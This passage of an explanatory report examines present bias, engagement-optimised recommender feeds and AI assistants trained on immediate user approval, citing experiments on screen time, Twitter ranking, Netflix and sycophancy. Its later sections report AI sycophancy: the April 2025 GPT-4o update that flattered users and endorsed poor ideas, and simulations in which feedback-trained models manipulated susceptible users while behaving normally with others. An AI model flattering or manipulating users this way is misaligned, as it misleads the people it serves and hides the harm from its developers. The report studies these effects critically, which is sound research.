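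The gap between money and other rewards may arise partly because money can be saved. Someone who receives 10 euros in an experiment today can spend them later, so her choice may reveal little about when she wants enjoyment. Warmth, food and video clips are harder to store. An experiment on digital addiction tested directly for self-control problems in phone use.

Another explanation is the timing of payments. Some researchers have concluded that people show little or no present bias for money when early and late payments are equally convenient. *How Soon is Now?* points out that many experimenters made them equally convenient by slightly delaying even the earliest payment, so participants may have shown no present bias because neither payment was immediate. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, found that this delay influences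 the estimates. They examined 220 estimates from 28 articles that used one method, in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. People were present-biased on average, but results varied widely between studies, and researchers had somewhat overreported the bias. Correcting for this overreporting weakened the difference between money and other rewards.

The most direct test is to give people the same choice twice, once in advance and once on the day. Cheung and colleagues did this with 697 low-income high school students in China, and reported in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (2022) that the bias was strong for both money and food. In their working paper, students who decided on the day took 7% more money on the earlier date than they had chosen in advance, but only 4.2% more food. The meta-analysis found the opposite order. The measures predicted some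 behavior outside the experiment, including drinking and school performance, so they seem to capture something real about the students. But an assistant that assumed the same average β for every user would misjudge many of them.

### Should the patient self decide?

If the owner wants one thing the evening before and another when the evening comes, a designer who cares about her welfare has to decide which choice to follow. Many economists favor the earlier one. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this the "long-run perspective" and define it as how a person would now want to behave in the future if she were fully informed. The evening before, neither the next evening nor the morning after it is the present, so she gives them equal weight and can compare them somewhat as an outsider would.

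One argument for this view is that inconsistency makes people easy to exploit. In *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, Callender (2022) explains that exponential discounting became a standard of rationality only after Strotz's proof. The owner would pay a trader 1 unit the evening before to switch from using the charge to saving it, then another unit the next evening to switch back, leaving her 2 units poorer. But this loss only shows that her discounting should be consistent. The impatient person with δ at 0.8 is consistent, and she would also use the charge every evening and lose 730 units a year. Criticizing her requires the further claim that the timing of a benefit doesn't matter in itself. Many philosophers accept this claim, and Callender reports that they commonly dismiss discounting the future as irrational, while economists often allow it at a constant rate.

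A better argument avoids taking sides between the two selves. Suppose that on the first evening of the year the owner must choose one rule for all 365 evenings. Even with her bias, always using the charge is worth 10 + 364 × 7 = 2,558 to her, and always saving it is worth 365 × 8.4 = 3,066, so she would choose to save it. She would make the same choice on every later evening except the last two of the year. Each evening she wants an exception for that evening only, but if she always gets it, she ends up with the rule she likes less. This is a social dilemma between one person's selves at different times. O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that comparing the welfare of selves who disagree is problematic, but note that most of their own comparisons are roughly of this kind, with one outcome better from every point of view.

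Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers. Each year the eldest dies and the next takes over the estate. Being first doesn't entitle the first brother to bind the rest to his plan. Strotz concludes that "consumer sovereignty," the principle that people should get what they choose, has no meaning here, because it leaves open which self is the consumer. He still suggests that people can be trusted to divide benefits between dates that are all at least a couple of years away, and that the choices to worry about are those that bring immediate pleasure but leave people worse off later.

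The patient self can also be wrong about the present. Comfort in the evening counts toward the owner's welfare as much as comfort in the morning, and she can only guess the evening before how much she will enjoy that evening's warmth. If the house turns out colder than she expected and the warmth is worth 13 to her, using the charge that evening is better even with no discounting. A record of her choices would not show whether she had responded to the cold or given in to a bias worth correcting.

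Plans can also be too strict. Strotz notes in passing that if people gave a later date more weight than the present, they would become misers, saving for a treat that they keep postponing. He thought real misers had usually come to love money for itself. But an assistant that always enforced the more patient choice could similarly postpone a person's holiday year after year. Strotz also observes that people can commit themselves for the sake of immediate pleasure, for example by taking on debt, and he asks whether anyone should be free to sell himself into bondage that way.

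Finally, impatience may be a sensible response to risk. If there is a 30% chance that a promised benefit never arrives, 12 units tomorrow are worth 8.4 on average, so 10 units now are the better choice. If both options are in the future and depend on the same promise, they are worth 8.4 and 7, so the 12 units are the better choice. Someone with no bias would therefore give the same answers in a one-day experiment as someone with a β of 0.7. Asking again on the day, as Cheung and colleagues did, helps distinguish the two, because an unbiased person whose doubts hadn't changed would stick to her first answer.

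Poverty makes the question harder. Strotz considered several habits of poorer Americans imprudent, including that they "overheat their homes when they have money for a bucket of coal." He blamed a lack of training in planning ahead. The writers he drew on blamed the anxiety that comes with a low and irregular income, but Strotz objected that such anxiety could just as well lead to careful budgeting. Under either explanation, a family that has been cold all week and can't be sure of keeping its money until the next may be right to light the fire now. An assistant that held this family to last week's heating plan would be assuming that Strotz was right to call the habit imprudent.

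## Recommender systems that learn from what users click and watch

Like the assistant that used the owner's battery charge every evening, a video service that ranks clips by past viewing learns from the moments when present bias is strongest. The operator of a feed also chooses what people see next. If it keeps whatever holds them longest, it may end up with the clips they find hardest to stop watching, even though nobody at the company planned this.

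*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this process. The company in the model wants only to make its users better off, but it can't see how much they benefit, only how long they stay. The paper compares the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach.

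### Two selves and one feed

In the model, a user watches one item after another. An impulsive self and a reflective self share control over when she stops, and four numbers describe her situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to her reflective self, as long as that self still wants to watch.
- *W* is the value of what she would otherwise have done in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that her reflective self wants another. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
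- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to her impulsive self. When one does, she goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

A session starts with the items she wants. There are 1/(1 − *q*) of them on average, and each leaves her better off by *v* − *W*. When her reflective self has had enough, she can leave only if the last item did not appeal to her impulsive self. She therefore watches at least one unwanted item with probability *p*, at least two with probability *p*², at least three with probability *p*³, and so on. These probabilities add up to *p*/(1 − *p*), which is the average number of unwanted items. Each one costs her *W* and gives her nothing. On average, then:

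session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Utility here is what the user's reflective self gains from the visit compared with not opening the app. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It knows how visits turn out on average, so it stays away if the expected utility is negative.

Suppose *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, so she wants ten items on average. The table shows what happens as the items become more compelling, first with *v* fixed at 2 and then with *v* rising along with *p*.

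| *p* | Items watched | Utility if *v* = 2 | Utility if *v* = 2 + 0.4*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 | 3.6 |

With *v* fixed, every increase in *p* lengthens her sessions and makes her worse off. At *p* = 0.8 she watches 14 items instead of 10, and her utility drops from 10 to 6. At *p* = 10/11 she watches 20 items and gains nothing overall. If *p* rises further, the visit is no longer worth it, so she quits and her session length drops from 20 to 0. An operator that tracked only session length would have seen steady improvement until she left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only *p* varies, sessions are always longest when utility is exactly zero. They think this may explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

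Longer sessions can also mean the user is better off. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises from 0.9 to 13/14 because the items hold her real interest for longer, her sessions also grow from 10 items to 14, and her utility rises to 14. An operator that sees a 14-item session can't tell whether her utility was 14 or 6. A charity that built a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed for her benefit would have the same problem if it had only the same data.

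Compelling items are often better too. A well-told science video may be both harder to turn off and more worth watching. In the last column of the table, value rises with *p*, and utility peaks at 11 when *p* is 0.5. An operator that aimed for the longest sessions would raise *p* far past this point, to about 0.93, where she watches nearly 24 items and again gains nothing. The first small increase in *p* helps only if *v* rises by more than *W*(1 − *q*), here 0.1, per unit of *p*. So the model gives no general reason to make feeds dull. The operator needs to know what kind of content it has, and it can't learn that from session length alone.

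For these results, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. But the reflective self, like the patient self that plans next week's heating, may undervalue fun. They also assume that items do not change in quality during a session or adapt to what the user has just watched. Finally, they assume that the user stops benefiting at a random moment, but they get similar behavior when the value of each item declines steadily instead.

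The assumption that she foresees how her visits will go matters more. A user who underestimated *p* could keep visiting after her expected utility had turned negative, and the operator wouldn't be warned by her quitting. Assuming that the company means well isolates the measurement problem. A company that earns money from advertising has another reason to prefer long sessions, whether or not they benefit the user.

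### What Twitter users said about their tweets

The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. One way to find out is to ask people about the items in their own feeds, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did with 806 users of Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's default timeline ranked tweets by how likely the user was to reply, retweet, linger for two minutes or engage in some other way.

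Over two weeks in February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each participant. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed, which is what Twitter showed people who turned the ranking off. Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order, and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

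The researchers reported differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. A difference of 0.2 SD is usually considered small. Overall, participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets (by 0.06 SD), but they valued the political tweets in the ranked timeline less than those in the chronological one (by 0.18 SD). The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24 SD). Participants felt angrier after reading them (0.27 SD), but also a little happier (0.12 SD).

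By users' own account, ranking by engagement did slightly better than no ranking. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems mostly show people things they don't want. But the gain was modest for a system with so much data on each user, and Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranking. The political tweets are the clearest sign of a gap between time spent and what users want, because the ranking seemed to succeed by time spent while choosing political tweets that users liked less.

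Ranking by what people say they want can push out posts from the other political side. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each participant's roughly twenty tweets by their stated preferences, the top ten contained less anger and less political hostility, mostly because tweets from the other side had dropped out. Hostility *toward* the other side stayed about the same. The researchers caution that this is a small pool of tweets, and that a platform could find civil tweets from the other side by searching more widely.

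A quick answer about each of twenty tweets is also only a rough guide to what a user would prefer on reflection. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered only one point in time. Milli and colleagues note that Guess and colleagues found no significant effect of ranking on users' hostility toward the other party in a 2023 experiment on the Facebook and Instagram feeds, over periods of up to three months.

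### How much screen time people would rather avoid

People can say in a survey that they would like a different feed without giving anything up. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, observed what people did when they could limit their own future use. They define digital addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using an app today increases use later, and self-control problems, in which people use it more than they would have chosen in advance.

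In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set a daily limit for each app, which took effect the next day and which they usually couldn't override on the spot. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group offered limits spent 22 minutes a day less on the apps than people without this option, a reduction of 16%. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the option for three weeks, which suggests that many of them expected to overuse the apps without it.

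The researchers also offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes (39%) less per day. Some of their earlier use was evidently habit, because after the payments stopped they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day less for the next three.

Allcott and colleagues used these results in an economic model to estimate that, without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. This is more than double the direct effect of the limits, because using an app less today also weakens tomorrow's habit. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how fast habits fade, though most of the alternatives they tried made the effect larger. They also expect that the limits would have had a smaller effect if they had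 simply offered them, instead of walking participants through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time.

The 31% measures how much people use these services beyond their own plans, whether the cause is the ranking, notifications, messages from friends or boredom. It is not the share of use that recommendation algorithms cause, because the experiment did not change anyone's feed and the total includes time in web browsers.

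The size of the problem varies widely from person to person. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change their phone use at all. As with present bias, a correction based on the average would be wrong for many people.

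The measured effects on well-being are small. Paying people to cut back improved an overall index by 0.09 SD. The limits improved it by 0.04 SD, which may be due to chance. People concentrated better, but neither treatment significantly affected happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. These reductions lasted a few weeks at most, so the results don't show the effects of years of heavy use. In other experiments that the brief cites, four weeks without Facebook improved a similar index by 0.09 SD, and five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a related one by about 0.05 SD.

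Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse of social media costs $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year across the roughly 254 million Americans who use it. But they also cite estimates of the consumer surplus from individual platforms (the value people get beyond what they pay) that range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year in the United States. People can overuse a service and still be much better off with it than without it.

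In the two-selves model at *p* = 0.8, 4 of the user's 14 items are unwanted, or 29%, which is close to the 31% in the experiment. But she loses 4 of her 10 units of utility to those items, a larger share than the dollar estimates suggest. One likely reason is that Kleinberg and colleagues count an unwanted item as worthless, whereas an extra ten minutes on a real app may be only slightly worse than the alternative.

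The results may not describe current use. Short-form video has grown greatly since 2020, and the participants were all 18 or older, with an average age of 34. In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive social media. The verdict concerned intent, whereas in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues a company can cause overuse without intending to.

### What personalization adds

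Recommendations also help people find things they would otherwise have missed. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of viewing choices to data on two million Netflix users and about 7,000 titles. They compared some of the model's predictions with the results of a randomized experiment, and the two matched fairly well. They estimated that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix used the kind of algorithm it had ten years earlier, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random.

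Most of the extra viewing that Netflix's recommendations produced came from matching titles to users well, rather than from simply showing people titles. The researchers compared how likely a user was to watch a title that Netflix had recommended to her with how likely an average user was to watch it without a recommendation. Just over half of the difference arose because the first user was already more inclined to watch the title. Another 42% came from directing recommendations to people on whom they had an especially large effect, and only about 7% from the effect of showing the title to anybody. The researchers decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit, because the same rise in viewing could have different causes.

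*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from an experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers, which ran for 60 days in early 2025. One group got recommendations from an algorithm frozen at the start, while the other got every improvement Netflix released during the experiment. The group with the improvements watched for 0.37% longer, played 1.2% more distinct titles and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. It also watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter.

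These gains are small, but they came from about two months of routine work on a system that Netflix had been refining for two decades. The pattern looks more like better matching than compulsion, since the number of different titles grew by a larger percentage than viewing time. But the share of titles that people watched for at least half an hour and the share they rated positively both fell slightly, perhaps because people were trying more titles they were less sure about. The ratio of positive to negative ratings did not change. All the researchers worked for Netflix during the project.

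Buying a sofa is probably somewhat better evidence of what is good for someone than watching one more clip, because the buyer has to pay for the sofa and live with it. Uğurel and Yabe describe a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues at Wayfair, an online furniture store, that compared personalized rankings with a bestseller list that was the same for everyone. Personalization substantially increased consumer surplus, though some shoppers gained much more than others.

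### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

It can be hard to tell whether a more engaging feed is better for its users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a 2022 campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. The company had 28 celebrities record short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, it raised the ranking of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, until each had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

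The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. Because it rarely showed them any, it received little data to correct the mistake. The sleep reminders supplied that data, and afterward the recommender showed more celebrity entertainment.

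They regard this partly as an improvement, because the feeds now matched people's tastes more closely. That may be true during the day. But the company had run the campaign because it considered late-night use unhealthy, and late-night use rose most. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, the new clips may have had a higher *v*, a higher *p* or both, and the viewing data isn't enough to tell which. Asking users the next morning whether they were glad they had stayed up would have been more informative.

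The size of the effect calls for some caution. Only about 18% of the treated users received a reminder clip, compared with 2% of the others. If the clips caused the increase, their effect on people who received one because of the campaign must have been about six times the average effect. That is surprisingly large for a single clip, generally under thirty seconds long. But even a much smaller effect would show that a feature meant to protect users can also become training data for the system it is meant to restrain.

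### Do return visits show that people benefit?

A common defense of recommender systems is that a company with long-term interests doesn't want users to regret their visits. Someone who feels they wasted an evening may not come back, so a service that optimizes for return visits or subscriber retention should end up serving people's lasting interests. This argument has some merit, because opening an app is often more deliberate than watching the next clip. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app.

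But the model also shows that return visits can be a poor measure of how much a user benefits. At *p* = 0.9, the user watches 19 items and gains only 1 unit, but she still comes back because 1 is better than nothing. A user who gains 10 units comes back too. The operator would see return visits fall only once the benefit had disappeared.

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to get more information from the timing of visits. They find it unrealistic that a user either always returns or never does, so they let each past session raise the rate at which she returns. The increase has an impulsive part and a part that reflects real benefit. If *s* is the time since a session, that session adds

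*a*₁*d*₁e^(−*d*₁*s*) + *a*₂*d*₂e^(−*d*₂*s*)

to her rate of return. Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the numbers of further visits that the session triggers on average through impulse and through benefit, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the speeds at which the two effects fade. The crucial assumption is that *d*₁ is larger than *d*₂, so that impulse fades faster.

Suppose a session triggers, on average, 0.4 return visits through impulse and 0.2 through benefit, and that these effects fade exponentially at rates of 2 and 0.1 per day. Right after the session, impulse adds 0.8 visits a day and benefit adds 0.02. Three days later, impulse adds 0.002 and benefit 0.015. Early returns therefore mostly reflect impulse and later ones benefit. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, an operator with enough data could separate the two effects and recommend items for their benefit alone.

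Agarwal and colleagues have so far tested the method only on synthetic data generated from the model it assumes. In these tests, the method achieved the highest possible utility. Optimizing for engagement achieved only about half as much, even when a user's impulsive and reflective tastes conflicted slightly. This shows that the calculation works if the assumptions hold, but not that real users behave this way. Agarwal and colleagues also warn against simply maximizing the number of daily users, since an operator could do that by making every session so compelling that impulse kept bringing people back.

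Retention takes a long time to measure, so companies train their systems on faster signals. Aridor and colleagues say that Netflix's recommender optimizes for signals such as plays and positive ratings, as proxies for retention. Netflix (2024) explained on its blog that a new version of a recommender may earn higher proxy rewards and yet leave members less satisfied in the long term. The company then adjusts the proxy and tests again. This can fix a proxy that predicts retention poorly, but it doesn't help if retention is a poor measure of welfare, because the company judges the result by retention.

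Habit is the main reason to doubt that second link. Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut back on the apps, and their use was still lower more than three weeks after the payments ended. If habits last for weeks, an operator that assumes impulse fades within days will mistake some habit for benefit. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model long-term addiction, but they expect their method to indicate benefit better than engagement does across many users. They cite evidence that people who benefit more from a service tend to stay longer. The habit experiment did not directly test their method, because it measured minutes of use rather than return visits. Habit can also be good, as when someone keeps returning to a language course because what she has learned makes the next lesson more rewarding.

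How well retention measures welfare probably depends on the service. A Netflix subscriber pays every month and can consider whether it is worth the money, although some people forget to cancel. Users of a free app never have to decide whether it is worth paying for. In both cases, retention doesn't measure harm to people who don't use the service.

An operator could check whether users return out of habit by offering a random group of them limits like those Allcott and colleagues offered. If most daily users left the limits off, that would support the view that they return because they benefit. If many set limits and kept them, that would be evidence that they would rather have skipped some of their visits.

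## AI assistants trained on immediate approval

The ratings that developers use to train AI assistants seem to be better evidence of an answer's value than clicks or return visits, because the rater has read the answer and judged it. But raters usually judge an answer before they have acted on it. If a man asks an assistant for advice about a quarrel with his sister, the company can have his rating within a minute, though the quarrel may last for years.

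### How ratings can reward agreement

Suppose a man skipped his sister's wedding after an argument and asks an assistant whether he was right. The assistant could tell him that he was protecting himself and did nothing wrong, or that his sister was probably hurt and he could consider apologizing. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that ratings of single answers favor the first reply, because people rate an assistant higher when it seems supportive, agrees with them and helps them save face.

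Suppose 60% of raters prefer the reassuring answer to the alternative. The reward model, which turns such comparisons into scores, will rate the reassuring answer about 0.4 points higher, because a 0.4-point lead corresponds to a 60% chance of being preferred. Developers then adjust the assistant to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. If *k* is the strength of the penalty, the best balance between score and penalty comes from multiplying each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/*k*), where *r* is its score, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

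If the assistant originally gave the two answers equally often and *k* is 1, it now reassures the man 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred that answer. It reassures him 69% of the time when *k* is 0.5 and 98% when *k* is 0.1. A mild preference among raters can therefore lead the assistant to give the preferred answer almost every time.

Ratings can also favor answers that do the work for the user. A student stuck on a fraction problem may rate a full solution above a hint, and the solution may really be more useful to her that evening. But her rating doesn't record whether she later passed the exam.

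A company could ask them both three months later. It would have to work out which of perhaps hundreds of answers had made a difference, and how much was due to friends, teachers or luck. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, and they expect training to follow whatever signal is plentiful instead. Tests of new models often miss delayed effects too, because they score single answers or single sessions.

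Training an assistant on immediate approval does not inevitably make it flatter users. If most raters preferred candid answers, the same training would make the assistant more candid. Developers can also tell raters to give flattery lower scores. Evidence is therefore needed to show how much ratings favor agreement and whether that agreement harms anyone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one case in which approval data seems to have had this effect. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed poor ideas so readily that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

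The update had done well in OpenAI's own evaluations and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

OpenAI had changed several things at once and thought the combination might have caused the problem, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Users can object to flattery, and their complaints helped get the update reversed within days. Milder flattery, or flattery that does harm only later, might not provoke any complaints. Complaints can also push a company in opposite directions. Anderson and colleagues point out that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold.

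In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues found in simulations that models trained on user feedback can learn to manipulate susceptible users while behaving normally with everyone else. If few users are susceptible, the developer may not see the problem in the average rating.

### Training is only one possible cause

In a November 2026 paper, Denton and colleagues examine "alignment myopia," the narrow reliance on what people prefer in the moment, across four areas of a person's life: thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. In each, they contrast a benefit that users notice at once with a harm that may build up over time. For example, a chatbot can relieve someone's loneliness tonight but leave him less tolerant of friction with his friends a year from now. Ratings measure the relief but provide little information about the effect on his friendships.

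As they acknowledge, training can make such harms worse but is not their only cause. An assistant that never flatters anyone can still replace a call to a friend because it is useful. Companies have a commercial interest in frequent use, whatever training method they choose, and some users push an assistant to take their side.

The most direct test of Denton and colleagues' claim would be to train two assistants on different signals and compare their effects on users. None of the experiments below did this. Some compared agreeable assistants with less agreeable ones, which tests whether agreement itself does harm. Others compared people who had an AI assistant with people who didn't, and their results might have been the same if developers had never used ratings.

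### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known experiments on sycophancy, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how common sycophancy was by giving 11 models several thousand requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behavior. The models affirmed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided the writer was in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones, and Reddit readers are only one possible standard of who is right.

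The researchers then ran three randomized experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The model either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

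In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points on being right and 1 to 1.5 points on making amends. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones.

Participants in the live chat nevertheless rated the endorsing model's answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. This is direct evidence for the first step of the mechanism. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the answers that left people less willing to make up with the other person.

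Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people more contrite rather than endorsement making them less so. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants presumably had nothing to apologize for, and the endorsing model may have given them the better advice.

The researchers also told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. This made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A flattering friend might therefore do just as much harm, though few friends are available at any hour. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after a single exchange and didn't follow up to see whether anyone apologized.

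### Three weeks of agreeable advice

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral condition and followed people for longer. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no assistant. Over three weeks, those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three assistants ran on the same GPT-4o model with different instructions. The model added validation even when the researchers had not asked for any, so they had to run it a second time to remove the validation from the neutral answers.

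At the end, people with the agreeable assistant were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one, scoring 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale (a difference of 0.20 SD). They spent as much time with other people as before, and their mood was no different. But they felt only 0.13 points more understood by people than by the assistant, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group. This smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction between the groups.

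An effect of 0.20 SD is small, and the researchers had preregistered satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. They had also chosen topics on which uncritical support was likely to be a bad idea, so ordinary conversations might have less effect. It also isn't clear that anyone's relationships got worse, since a person who becomes less satisfied with friends who don't listen may be judging them fairly or unfairly. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeable assistant did not make participants blame the other party in a conflict more.

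In another part of the study, 500 people talked briefly with all three unlabeled assistants and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the agreeable assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a menu of styles probably won't be enough to prevent sycophancy. But the participants chose after three short exchanges with each assistant and knew nothing about the three-week results. Their choice was a revealed preference and doesn't show what they would want on reflection.

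### Following the advice

Many people say they act on advice from AI, so that advice can affect their welfare. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute describe a randomized trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked them about two weeks after the conversation, and the rate was still 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations.

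The advice did not improve people's well-being, which means that willingness to follow an assistant's advice is a poor sign that the advice is helping. The result is not evidence of harm, and two weeks is a short time for a career change to pay off. The 75% is also self-reported and may be too high, because people like to think they act on good advice.

People are somewhat selective about which AI advice they follow. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues, who varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice and found that people seldom adopted badly justified advice. This selectiveness gives people some protection against poorly argued advice, but an assistant that is good at flattery may also be good at justifying what it says.

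### Effort and skill

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when effortless help stops. In three randomized experiments of about 13 to 15 minutes, some people had an assistant based on GPT-5 for a series of problems, and it already had every answer. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. The table shows the average results on those last three.

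| Task (participants analyzed) | Solved: AI group | Solved: others | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this test by copying answers. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on a short test that everyone took before the AI became available. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipped problems could have been due to chance.

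How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked without AI. People chose how to use the assistant, though, so the two groups may already have differed in motivation.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work seem slower than it should be, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they are capable of. A simpler explanation is that the other group had spent the whole session practicing. In that case the assistant had replaced practice rather than damaged anyone's ability, which matters much more to a student than to someone who needs to add two fractions once. Participants earned the same whether or not their answers were correct, so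 they lost no money by giving up. The researchers tested them immediately, so nobody knows whether the difference would have lasted until the next day.

Experiments on real learning have found similar effects. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found in a small trial that programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well afterwards than those who learned it without help. Liu and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which GPT-4's help during math practice made high school students worse at solving problems alone. A version that guided the students instead of just giving them answers reduced this harm.

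Other evidence on tutoring is more favorable. According to Denton and colleagues, researchers have shown that tutoring systems built before generative AI improve learning, and early evidence suggests that carefully designed generative systems can too. So AI help doesn't have to weaken skills. But a system that makes students do some of the work may look worse in a comparison of single answers, which would give developers a reason not to build one unless they also measured what students learned.

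Changes in skill across a whole population are much harder to measure. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study that raised concern about doctors losing skill at colonoscopies after working with AI, but without random assignment it can't rule out other changes in the doctors' work as the cause. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, notes that companies' usage records show which tasks people bring to AI, but not whether they get better at doing those tasks alone. She concludes that nobody has shown AI to be eroding skills at that scale, and that existing data couldn't settle the question either way. She proposes linking usage records, with users' consent, to independent tests of their skills.

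### Two weeks without AI

If AI help replaces practice, it may also replace asking another person. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* by paying 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked more than thirty services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. Most participants weren't using ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

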